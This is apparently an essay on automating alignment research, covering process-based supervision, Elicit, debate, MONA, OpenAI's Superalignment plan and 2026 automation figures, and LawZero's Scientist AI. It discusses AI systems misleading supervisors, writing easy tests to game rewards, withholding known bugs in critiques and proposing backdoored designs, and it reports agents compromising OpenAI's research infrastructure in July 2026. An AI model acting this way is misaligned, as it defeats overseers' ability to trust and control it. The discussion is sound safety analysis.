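Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons why process-based systems should be safer. First, training on outcomes encourages whatever raises the measured outcome. A powerful system will eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that raises the measurement more easily than doing what people wanted. Training that never uses the measurement doesn't encourage this. Second, a component with a small, understandable job and little memory has less room for knowledge and plans that people cannot follow.

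They expected the approach to help alignment research because it needs no outcome data. Such data are expensive or impossible to collect for alignment research, as they are for policy decisions and forecasts that span decades. Otherwise, they expected AI to improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, persuading them and developing toxic molecules. If people could break alignment research into short tasks that they know how to demonstrate and judge, models could learn those too. OpenAI published its own plan for automating alignment research in the same year.

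This argument assumes that people judge steps better than they judge results. On fuzzy tasks, reviewers may misjudge the steps too, and a system would then learn to produce steps that convince them, whether or not they are correct. Process-based supervision therefore still leaves the system a reason to mislead its supervisor, even though it removes a reason to tamper with the world.

Stuhlmüller and Byun were also unsure that process-based systems could compete. Developers can almost always improve a system on a given measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then no longer have clear, separate jobs. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought systems could combine process-based and outcome-based training, and that a little outcome-based training in a mostly process-based system would probably be acceptable. Drexler's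 services fall between the two approaches, since each has a defined role but may learn how to perform it from results.

### Elicit and Iterated Decomposition

Ought applied these ideas in Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and answers questions about them. Many of its users worked in fields such as medicine and psychology, where they compared randomised trials. In *AMA Ought*, an online question-and-answer session, the team said that Elicit drew on the Semantic Scholar collection of papers and that users and paid contractors helped check its answers. Elicit offered about 20 standard questions about a paper, and users could add their own.

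The user chose the research question and judged the answer, Ought's programmers decided on the steps, and the models carried them out. In a project on sycophancy, such a system could do much of the reading, and people would run the experiments.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved the reasoning steps. A developer starts with the simplest way of dividing a task and tests it on papers for which people have already written correct answers. A program called ICE records every question to the model and every reply, so the developer can trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it. The developer then divides that step further, rewrites its instructions or supplies more context, and runs the test again.

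One of their three tasks was to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method ranked the paragraphs of a paper by relevance and gave the top one to an OpenAI language model. It misclassified 14 of 48 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the ranking had missed the clearest mention of it. The team's new procedure listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group, as the researchers did when they read such papers themselves. It also checked every paragraph for evidence of a placebo and combined the results.

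The second task was to extract the experiments in a paper, the groups in each experiment, and how well the participants kept to their treatment. The third was to answer specialists' questions about papers on language processing. Accuracy rose on all of them:

| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
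| Identify the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well participants kept to treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions on language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, although some of the tests were small, and careful reasoning contributed less to them than the method might suggest. ICE's records showed that almost all the improvement in detecting placebos came from asking the model about every paragraph, and very little from the steps that imitated the researchers' own reasoning. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions mostly worked by helping the model make better use of long texts, which newer models need less help with.

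The developers also had the correct answers throughout. They used those answers to find a good process, but the main attraction of process-based supervision is that it should work when nobody has the answers. The language-processing questions provide some reassurance, because the team reused the method it had developed for medical papers, with new examples, and again outperformed the alternatives it tried. So a process that people refine where they can check the answers may also work where they can't. But conceptual alignment research is very different from answering questions about another field's papers.

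Reppert and colleagues expected that language models would eventually design the steps themselves, diagnose errors and revise the procedure during a task. The model would then choose what to do next, so the system as a whole would be more agentic, even if each call to the model only answered a question. Wen and colleagues later compared fixed workflows with agents that chose their own steps, to test how much this freedom helps.

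### Reasoning that is hard to divide or check

Some reasoning may not divide into small pieces. A student who solves a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook relies on concepts and habits from all the earlier exercises. If a thousand people who had never opened the book each had 15 minutes to work on the problem, they would have to put that understanding into words and pass it to one another. They could do it in principle, because simple steps can carry out any computation, but somebody would have to find the right steps. Expert judgement in alignment can be just as hard to put into words. For example, the testers who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off could not point to a failed test.

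Combining the pieces can also go wrong. Press and colleagues (2022), whose work Reppert and colleagues summarise, found that when a language model had answered every part of a question correctly, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. It did better when it wrote out follow-up questions and answered them.

Dividing a question into sub-questions can make a model's reasoning easier to trust, even where it does not improve the answer. When a model writes out its reasoning in one go, the written steps may not be what led to the answer. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* tested a method in which the model answers each sub-question in a fresh context, so that irrelevant hints in the original question are less likely to influence it. With this method, the written steps more accurately reflected how the model had reached its answer.

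But an argument can be open to inspection and still be impossible to check. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found this while studying debate, a method in which two AI systems defend rival answers in front of a human judge. People played the AI systems, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

The dishonest debater begins with a false answer and looks for a related claim that would support it. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say, and have about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is false. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats this for each new claim. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only say there is probably a mistake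 somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is hard to factor. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false, but they can't always tell which. If they could, they could keep halving the range until they found a factor, and the number would be easy to factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, but they were able to construct harder cases for every physics question they had been studying.

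Random checks do not solve the problem. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and a judge checks 50 at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%. If 100 steps were wrong, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. People can therefore trust a long argument if its conclusion would survive a few mistakes, or if they have time to check nearly all of it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Long honest arguments are also likely to contain mistakes, since 100 independent steps that are each 99% certain have only a 37% chance of all being right.

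This limits what people can learn from any AI that explains itself, whether it is a predictor or an agent. In empirical research, researchers can often avoid the problem by testing the conclusion directly, but conceptual research has few such tests.

### Steps that a supervisor would not choose

Karnofsky later took up a version of process-based supervision that he credited mainly to Christiano. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, explains how it would work. The AI thinks in isolation, for hours if necessary, and then proposes an action, such as sending an email or running a command. Occasionally, a person rates a proposal before it takes effect. Training uses only these ratings, and each one affects only the thinking since the previous action. A simple program can carry out the other proposals immediately.

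Unlike Ought's version, this one does not require people to understand how the AI thinks between actions. It also allows the AI to act, but rules out rewarding it for the consequences of its actions. Byrnes agrees that this would prevent one route to disaster, in which a system gains a little money or influence by chance, performs better because of it, and gradually learns to seek more. He still expects a capable system to develop long-term goals of its own, because thinking about the future helps it predict what a supervisor will approve.

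His bigger complaint is that such a system might never accomplish anything important. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a supplier how it tempers the steel in its bolts. This may be the right question, but a supervisor who has not followed the project in detail can't distinguish it from a thousand similar ones that would waste time. If the supervisor has to redo most of the work to tell, the AI has saved little effort.

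Requests for information are also hard to supervise. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The supervisor does not know whether the AI is really unsure. Training would therefore favour requests that seem informative to the supervisor, which may not be the ones that fill gaps in the AI's knowledge. Byrnes also mentions a famous move by AlphaGo that went against what human players are taught. A system that needed human approval in advance would not have learned to play it.

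These objections apply to research, where the best next experiment can depend on a hunch formed during the previous ten. The *TASTE* study also found that experienced safety researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. If they disagree as often about individual steps, their approval will be a poor guide to which steps are good.

However, people can approve an experiment without foreseeing its result. When researchers search for a threshold by halving the range, for example, anyone can see why the next run should test the midpoint. Both the AI and the supervisor then learn something new before they choose again. Step-by-step approval allows this kind of discovery, but it stops the AI from learning to take steps whose value people cannot see in advance, even with an explanation. Byrnes's argument is about future systems that learn somewhat as human brains do, and he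 allows that for the models of 2023 the approach might do no harm, or even help.

### From mathematics to MONA

Early experiments in mathematics were encouraging. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on word problems. According to Reppert and colleagues, feedback on the steps made the model's reasoning in that study more accurate and easier to interpret, but required more labelled examples. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that rewarding each correct step worked better than rewarding correct final answers, and produced the best model for mathematics at the time. Rewarding steps also directly trained the model to reason in a way that people endorse.

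Mathematics is a favourable case for supervising reasoning steps, because a reader can often tell whether a step is valid without knowing where the proof is going. Checking validity is not enough in a research project, because a valid step may not help answer the research question.

Reppert and colleagues had warned that outcome-based training would eventually perform much better unless developers built good tools for supervising steps. Companies later relied heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, as OpenAI did for o1. When a computer can check the final answer, developers do not have to pay people to label every step. Such training works best on tasks whose outcomes can be graded, and it brings back the risk that models learn to cheat the check.

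In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the benefits of reinforcement learning while removing some of that risk. Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward if the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for the first step includes the rewards that follow, *r*₁ + *r*₂, so the model can learn to write easy tests that make the second reward easier to earn. Under MONA, the credit for the first step is *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the tests will be. The later reward therefore doesn't influence how the model learns to write tests.

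Farquhar and colleagues tested this method on software development, loan applications and simple grid-based simulations, and found that it can reduce cheating that takes several steps to succeed. The method does not prevent cheating within a single step, so in the example the model could still write a program that passes the tests without doing what the user needs.

An agent trained with MONA could still run and repair experiments for days. It differs from an ordinary agent in what training encourages it to plan for. This weakens the link between long-horizon work and long-term goals, which Yudkowsky considered very hard to break. Byrnes, who regards MONA as the same idea he criticised in 2023, would still expect some long-term goals to appear. MONA also has a drawback, since the agent's early choices can only become as good as the overseer's foresight. On outcome-gradable tasks, this means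 ignoring a reliable score that could have shown which choices worked. Fuzzy tasks have no such score, so training has to rely on human judgement anyway.

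## OpenAI's plan, from language models to automated researchers

OpenAI's 2022 plan for automating alignment research also relied on people to judge work that no computer could score. *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate difficult work, and eventually training them to do alignment research. OpenAI was planning for models it did not yet have, since its main assistant model at the time, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions), sometimes failed to follow simple ones.

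### Language models as a starting point

OpenAI thought language models were well suited to automating alignment research. They had learned a lot about human values from the internet, and people can phrase many research tasks as questions or requests for code. OpenAI also wrote that, out of the box, these models "aren't independent agents" and so don't pursue their own goals in the world. They would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields, not unrestricted internet access or skill at everything. OpenAI expected such a narrow system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one.

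This sounds like Karnofsky's tool, but OpenAI ultimately wanted its models to conceive, implement and study new alignment techniques while people reviewed the work. The models would therefore have to run and fix experiments as well as answer questions. The phrase "out of the box" refers to a model that has only learned to predict text, which developers can then train further or connect to tools. WebGPT, one of the models OpenAI hoped to build on, already browsed the web for quotations to support its answers.

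Leike, who led the alignment work, had set a deliberately modest goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Carlsmith's "alignment MVP" builds on this idea. Leike thought the main obstacle was a shortage of researchers, since his team had many more promising ideas than people to pursue them.

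The system would not have to be smarter than the best experts. It could suggest 100 ideas, or a million, and people could pick the best, because Leike found it much easier to recognise a promising idea than to come up with one. He also thought a system could be very helpful without interacting with the real world, so a predictor would qualify.

Picking from a million ideas works well if reviewers' mistakes are random and fairly small. If reviewers share a bias, perhaps towards elegant theories, they may choose the idea that best fits it, and a larger pool makes this worse. OpenAI had some evidence that AI could help people review. On a summarisation task, people found 50% more flaws when a model supplied critical comments, and the comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. However, OpenAI warned that this kind of help could amplify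 subtle biases in the assistant.

OpenAI also acknowledged that even the least capable models that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous if they weren't properly aligned. Leike also worried that a system that could do empirical alignment research could probably speed up other AI research, because the two involve much the same daily work.

### Superalignment and long-term goals

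In July 2023 OpenAI turned the plan into a programme called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. They planned to first build and align a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It would help align a better version of itself, which would help align the next, until one could work out how to align superintelligence.

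In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from that month, Daniel Filan objected that such a researcher would have to plan towards goals. Leike answered that long-run goals were "not needed at all". People could give the system small, well-defined tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, or reading a finished paper and suggesting what to do next. It would only have to plan over the next few thousand tokens. A general recipe would then combine the tasks, as in Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to work towards a goal.

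Filan objected that someone who decides what to do next needs to have the whole project in mind. Leike agreed, but said that the prompt could state the broader aim. In training, a person would judge whether the suggested direction looked better than anything they could have thought of, and would reward the choice without waiting for the project to finish. This approach closely resembles MONA and depends just as much on the judge's foresight.

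Auto-GPT is an awkward example for an argument against long-term goals, because it is the kind of loop Tallinn had worried about. Such a loop acts as an agent even if each task is short. Leike's version would still differ from an ordinary agent because its training would never reward the model for results that arrive weeks later.

Leike accepted that training on the success of whole projects might produce a more capable system. He was willing to give up that extra capability, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. A chatbot has to compete with other companies' chatbots, but an automated alignment researcher only has to be useful to its owners, whose main alternative is to hire more people.

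He also wanted to know whether AI reviewers would report the problems they could detect. To test this, researchers could plant a subtle bug in some code, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed code from the original, and ask another copy to write a critique. If the first copy spotted the bug 90% of the time but the critiques mentioned it only 60% of the time (invented figures), the model would be failing to report problems it can recognise. Researchers can run this test on tasks too hard for them to solve, as long as they know the planted flaw makes the work worse.

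Filan worried that a model might learn to find things that seem wrong to people instead of things that are wrong. Leike considered this a valid concern and proposed training a deceptive model on purpose and measuring how hard it was to get past the reviewers.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, within days of announcing that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. The programme ended too early to show whether an approach based on small tasks would have been enough to automate alignment research.

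By then OpenAI had found another way to make its models better at research. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now the company's chief scientist, recalls that a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023, around the time of Leike's interview. He concluded from them that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three years later, such models operate computers and carry out research projects.

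### How much work is "most of the benefit"?

Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The last few per cent matter because, by Amdahl's law, automating a share *f* of the work makes research at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, even if AI does its share instantly. Automating 90% can make research at most 10 times as fast, and automating 99% can make it at most 100 times as fast.

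This matters for the claim that predictors could provide most of the benefit of agents. If predictors could do 90% of the work on a project and agents could do 99%, predictors would do nearly as much work as agents but provide only a tenth of the speed-up.

The formula also shows which alignment taxes a company can accept. If a safer method needs three times as much computing for the same answer, the company can buy more computers. But if the method needs one hour of a person's time for every ten hours of work it replaces, research can never become more than ten times as fast.

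However, the formula assumes that people can ignore the automated work, whereas OpenAI expected its researchers to spend more and more time reviewing it. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, and that checking the AI's share takes five hours regardless of its size:

| Share automated | Human hours without review | Speed-up | Human hours with review | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 times | 15 | 7 times |
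| 99% | 1 | 100 times | 6 | 17 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times | 5.1 | 20 times |

With review, the step from 90% to 99% makes research 2.5 times as fast instead of ten times, and the step to 99.9% adds little. Review therefore narrows the gap between predictors and agents, unless people check the agents' work much less carefully. Cutting review from five hours to one would help more than the step to 99.9%, raising the speed-up at 99% from 17 to 50.

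Computing power is another limit. If a company has only enough chips to double the number of experiments it runs, it cannot go beyond that, whether people or agents start them. Predictors and agents could then help mainly in choosing better experiments.

### What OpenAI's agents do in 2026

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment.

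In 2022 OpenAI argued that a narrow system would be enough for alignment research. It is now building a general AI researcher that it says can also do alignment research. The same system will therefore help develop the more capable models that need aligning, which is the drawback Leike had foreseen. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Of the categories OpenAI sorted this work into, writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest in January. It has grown since, as have technical help and monitoring runs. Some teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell so much that one team stopped. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output,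 but OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision that determines a month of work may take only a sentence.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Within a task, agents choose many of the steps and run the experiments, but over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

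In November OpenAI published a second report, with estimates of how often agents finish a task without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures for tasks of two lengths, measured by how long they would take a person:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

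Some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. The averages also don't show the wide gap Udinmwen reported between checking training runs and writing complex code.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised summarising such results by the length of task that an AI completes half the time. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. A rough calculation from this puts that length at a little over two hours for OpenAI's agents. This estimate does not contradict the claim about tasks that take days, because an intern works under direction and does not have to succeed every time. The estimate also applies only to the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over.

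The researchers have mixed views of the agents. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

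In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Automating 40% of the work would produce at most the same gain, and 40% is far below Leike's 99%. But the question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

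Giving agents so much access has also caused trouble. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Such delays reduce agents' speed advantage over predictors.

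### From single tasks to whole projects

Suppose a project takes a person one or two days and consists of four tasks of two to four hours each, all of which must succeed. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each task without help, and the chances are independent, it would complete the project about 4.5% of the time (0.46⁴).

OpenAI's figures suggest that this is too pessimistic. If a four-to-eight-hour task were just two shorter ones in a row, agents would complete 0.46², or 21%, of them, but they completed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. One likely reason is that agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. Another is that tasks vary in difficulty, so an agent that has managed the first half is probably working on one of the easier ones. Researchers may also hand over long tasks only when they expect the agent to do well.

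In other ways, the success rates for single tasks may overstate how well an agent would do on a whole project. In the sycophancy project, an agent might write a filter that removes the wrong outputs. It could then train the model, run the tests and analyse the scores without further error, and each of these tasks would look like a success. The conclusion would still be wrong, and nobody would know unless they checked the filter.

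Checking each task before starting the next would help in both situations. If someone can tell whether a task has worked and lets the agent retry when it hasn't, the chance of completing all four tasks rises from 4.5% to 25% with up to two attempts at each, and to 50% with up to three. This assumes the attempts are independent. An agent that has misunderstood the instructions may fail the same way every time, and a person would then have to explain the problem.

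The person would make at most 12 judgements over the whole project, so long-horizon work does not require complete autonomy, though it does need reliable checks. A program can check results on outcome-gradable tasks. For fuzzy tasks, a predictor could estimate the probability that a result is sound, and a person could decide whether to try again. The agent would still be useful for the hours of work between checks.

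### Figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI did this work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but no category was fully autonomous. These ratings could be wrong if Claude misjudges its own contribution.

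If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no other help, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a larger effect. A small team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

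These figures could both be right if much of the gain comes from work that people still lead. That would be encouraging for less autonomous systems, though many of these assistants run code and so are agents to some degree. But benchmark progress is not the same as research output, and METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

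Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It also reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. These results are hard to compare with the other companies' figures, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers delegate, while Anthropic's estimate covers AI research and development as a whole.

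These figures cover AI research in general, and none of the three companies gives a separate one for alignment. In his interview with Filan, Leike divided alignment work into two parts. One is ordinary engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, and he expected the whole industry to automate it. The other is working out what to study, for example which experiments would improve human oversight of AI. His team's job was to automate this second part, because experts disagreed so much about which directions were promising. The companies' figures are much more informative about the engineering than about choosing what to study.

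## Scientist AI as a research tool without goals

At the large AI companies, agents do more and more of the engineering while people decide what to study. LawZero has proposed nearly the reverse, in which its planned predictor, Scientist AI, would suggest explanations and work out which experiments could tell them apart, and people would run the experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this approach and argues that even experimental science may not need agents.

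### Theories and predictions

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what, written in ordinary or formal language so that people can inspect it.

The world model keeps many theories at once and gives each a weight. This weight is the probability of the data if the theory is true, multiplied by a starting weight that favours simple theories. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a theory's description halves its starting weight.

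Suppose a language model often drops correct answers when users object, and researchers have two theories about why. The doubt theory is that the model has little confidence in its answers and treats an objection as evidence. The pleasing theory is that it agrees with whoever it is talking to. If the pleasing theory takes three more bits to write down, it starts with an eighth of the doubt theory's weight. If it makes the results so far eight times as probable as the doubt theory does, the two theories end up with equal weight.

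A researcher might then ask what would happen if the user passed on a stranger's objection and made clear that they did not mind which answer was right. Suppose the doubt theory gives a 90% chance that the model still drops most of its correct answers, and the pleasing theory gives 10%. The inference machine takes the weighted average and answers 50%. Ordinary training often produces more confident answers, because a network that relies on one adequate explanation scores as well in training as one that considers several.

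Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the result. It could do much of its training on imaginary cases that the world model generates from its theories. The proposal compares this to AlphaGo's self-play, since the rules of Go fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. More computing power should bring the network's answers closer to what the theories imply, but it cannot show which of two theories is right when the data fit both.

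Scientist AI would have to learn the rules for how language models behave, because nobody knows them the way programmers know the rules of Go. According to the proposal itself, this general approach has worked less well when a system has to learn its world model. Researchers had also only tried the techniques for generating theories in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write.

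Much of the evidence about alignment comes from papers, which can be wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues propose rewriting training texts so that each claim comes with its source, a step they call contextualization. The system would learn that a team reported a result, and treat whether it is true as a separate question. For example, earlier papers mostly attributed sycophancy to preference training. Scientist AI could explain their agreement partly by how few researchers had tested the earlier stages of training.

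Its training also would not reward answers that reviewers like, which removes one cause of the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect on fuzzy tasks. But if nearly all the papers share a mistaken assumption, the system may have little evidence against it. LawZero also has to make contextualization work in practice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm.

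### Choosing an experiment

In the proposed research cycle, the world model turns existing data into weighted theories. The system then suggests experiments that would help decide between them, and people run or simulate one. Its result joins the data, the weights change, and the cycle repeats.

The system ranks experiments by expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty about the theories that an experiment should remove on average. The standard formula is:

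information gain = H(outcome) − average of H(outcome given theory)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has an entropy of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The average in the formula uses the weights of the theories.

Before researchers run the experiment with the stranger's objection, the chance that the model will drop most of its correct answers is 50%, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If they knew which theory was true, the chance would be either 90% or 10%, and the entropy would be 0.47 bits in both cases. The experiment therefore has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits.

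Another experiment might test whether longer objections make the model give way more often. A longer objection could suggest better evidence or a more annoyed user, so neither theory firmly predicts the result. If the chance of an increase is 60% under the doubt theory and 40% under the pleasing theory, the expected information gain is only 0.03 bits.

| Chance of the outcome under the doubt theory | Chance under the pleasing theory | Expected gain in bits |
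|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.92 |

The first row shows why the formula subtracts the second term. The outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but it would be just as uncertain if researchers knew the right theory, so they would learn nothing about the theories by observing it.

After the experiment with the stranger's objection, one theory will have a weight of 90%. After the one with longer objections, the leading theory will have only 60%. Researchers could repeat the weaker experiment until they were at least 90% sure, but this would take about 25 independent runs on average. The formula doesn't account for how much work each experiment takes, so the weaker one could still be the better choice. It gives more information per hour of work if the stronger one takes more than about 18 times as long.

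A program could easily score a short list of experiments in this way, but there are far too many possible experiments to list. The proposal therefore adds two more neural networks. The first learns to estimate an experiment's information gain from its description. To create a training example, a program picks an experiment, draws a theory from the world model, and has Scientist AI generate an outcome as if that theory were true. The program then divides the outcome's probability under the theory by its overall probability and takes the logarithm. With the stranger's objection, the more likely outcome under either theory gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and the less likely one gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The more likely outcome happens nine times in ten, so the average is again 0.53 bits. From many such examples, the network learns to estimate the average directly.

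The second network, the experiment generator, learns to suggest experiments with higher estimated gains more often. Because it does not always suggest the experiment with the highest estimated gain, researchers can choose from a varied set. This also helps when the estimates are wrong, since a generator that always looked for the highest estimate would tend to find experiments whose gain the first network had overestimated.

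The generator trains entirely in simulation, so it gets no reward for what happens when people run its experiments. The proposal warns that a search for informative experiments might still turn up plans to tamper with the source of the information. It would rule out such plans in advance and use another copy of Scientist AI to screen the remaining suggestions for danger and ethical problems.

The March 2026 overview by Fornasiere and colleagues describes one component that generates hypotheses and explanations and another that estimates probabilities, but no experiment generator. Scientist AI would have no drive to seek out experiments, and users could not give it one. The research cycle can work without such a drive. A researcher with 50 candidate experiments and two theories could ask Scientist AI 100 questions about the likely outcomes, one for each experiment under each theory, and use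 a few lines of code to calculate the gain from each experiment.

### Advice on superintelligence

The proposal would also use Scientist AI for alignment research. Scientist AI would help researchers work out whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how, or whether there are fundamental reasons why this is impossible. It could suggest experiments to test the assumptions behind rival answers, and help find a research path with strong assurances at every step. LawZero's researchers think people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous AI that somebody else has built.

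Their main reason for using a predictor is that an agent may be untrustworthy. If people ask an untrustworthy agent how to build a safe superintelligence, it might recommend a design that serves its own goals, such as one with an undetectable back door in its code. This argument is strongest for advice that people cannot check. When people can test a result directly, as in much of the sycophancy project, they don't need to trust the agent's goals as much, though they still have to worry about what else it does with its access.

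Trusting Scientist AI's advice is justified only if LawZero's training method really produces a predictor without goals. But even a completely honest Scientist AI may be unable to answer the question. Nobody has data on superintelligent agents, and theories that make the same predictions about today's models may make different ones about much more capable models. Scientist AI would then have to report that it was uncertain. That report would be valuable if it stopped a company from going ahead with false confidence, but it would not show the company how to build the system safely. Experiments on weaker models would help only if the rival theories make different predictions about those models too.

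Researchers would also need a version of Scientist AI that can answer questions about how agents behave. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse such questions, since users might otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. But one of the main questions in alignment research is how an AI agent would behave in a given situation. Access to the less restricted version would have to be tightly controlled, which could exclude many outside researchers.

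### Importance and missing theories

Information gain measures how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty, regardless of whether the answer matters. Suppose researchers think there is a 1% chance that a model is scheming and a 50% chance that it uses British spelling more often than American. An experiment that settled the spelling question would yield 1 bit, while one that settled whether the model is scheming would yield only 0.08 bits, because the researchers already expect the answer to be no. If they ranked experiments by information gain alone, the spelling experiment would score about 12 times as high.

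People can avoid this mistake by choosing the question first and comparing only experiments that would help answer it. They could also weight each possible answer by how much it would change their decisions. Both methods require someone to decide what matters. A predictor could inform that decision by estimating the consequences of being wrong, but Scientist AI would have no preferences from which to derive the weights. The research cycle therefore automates one part of research taste, judging which experiment would best answer a given question, and leaves people to choose the question.

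The calculation also depends on the correct theory being among those compared. Suppose the doubt theory and the pleasing theory are both wrong, and the model seems to drop its answers only because the scoring program misreads some of its outputs. The experiment with the stranger's objection would still have a calculated gain of 0.53 bits, and its result would make the researchers more confident in one of the two wrong theories.

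*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A network can use the peaks it has found to guess where others might be, but it can never be sure it has found them all. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes giving Scientist AI every theory that human scientists have put forward, so that it could miss only new ones. This helps less in a young field such as alignment, where people have had little time to propose the right theory.

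### People as the hands

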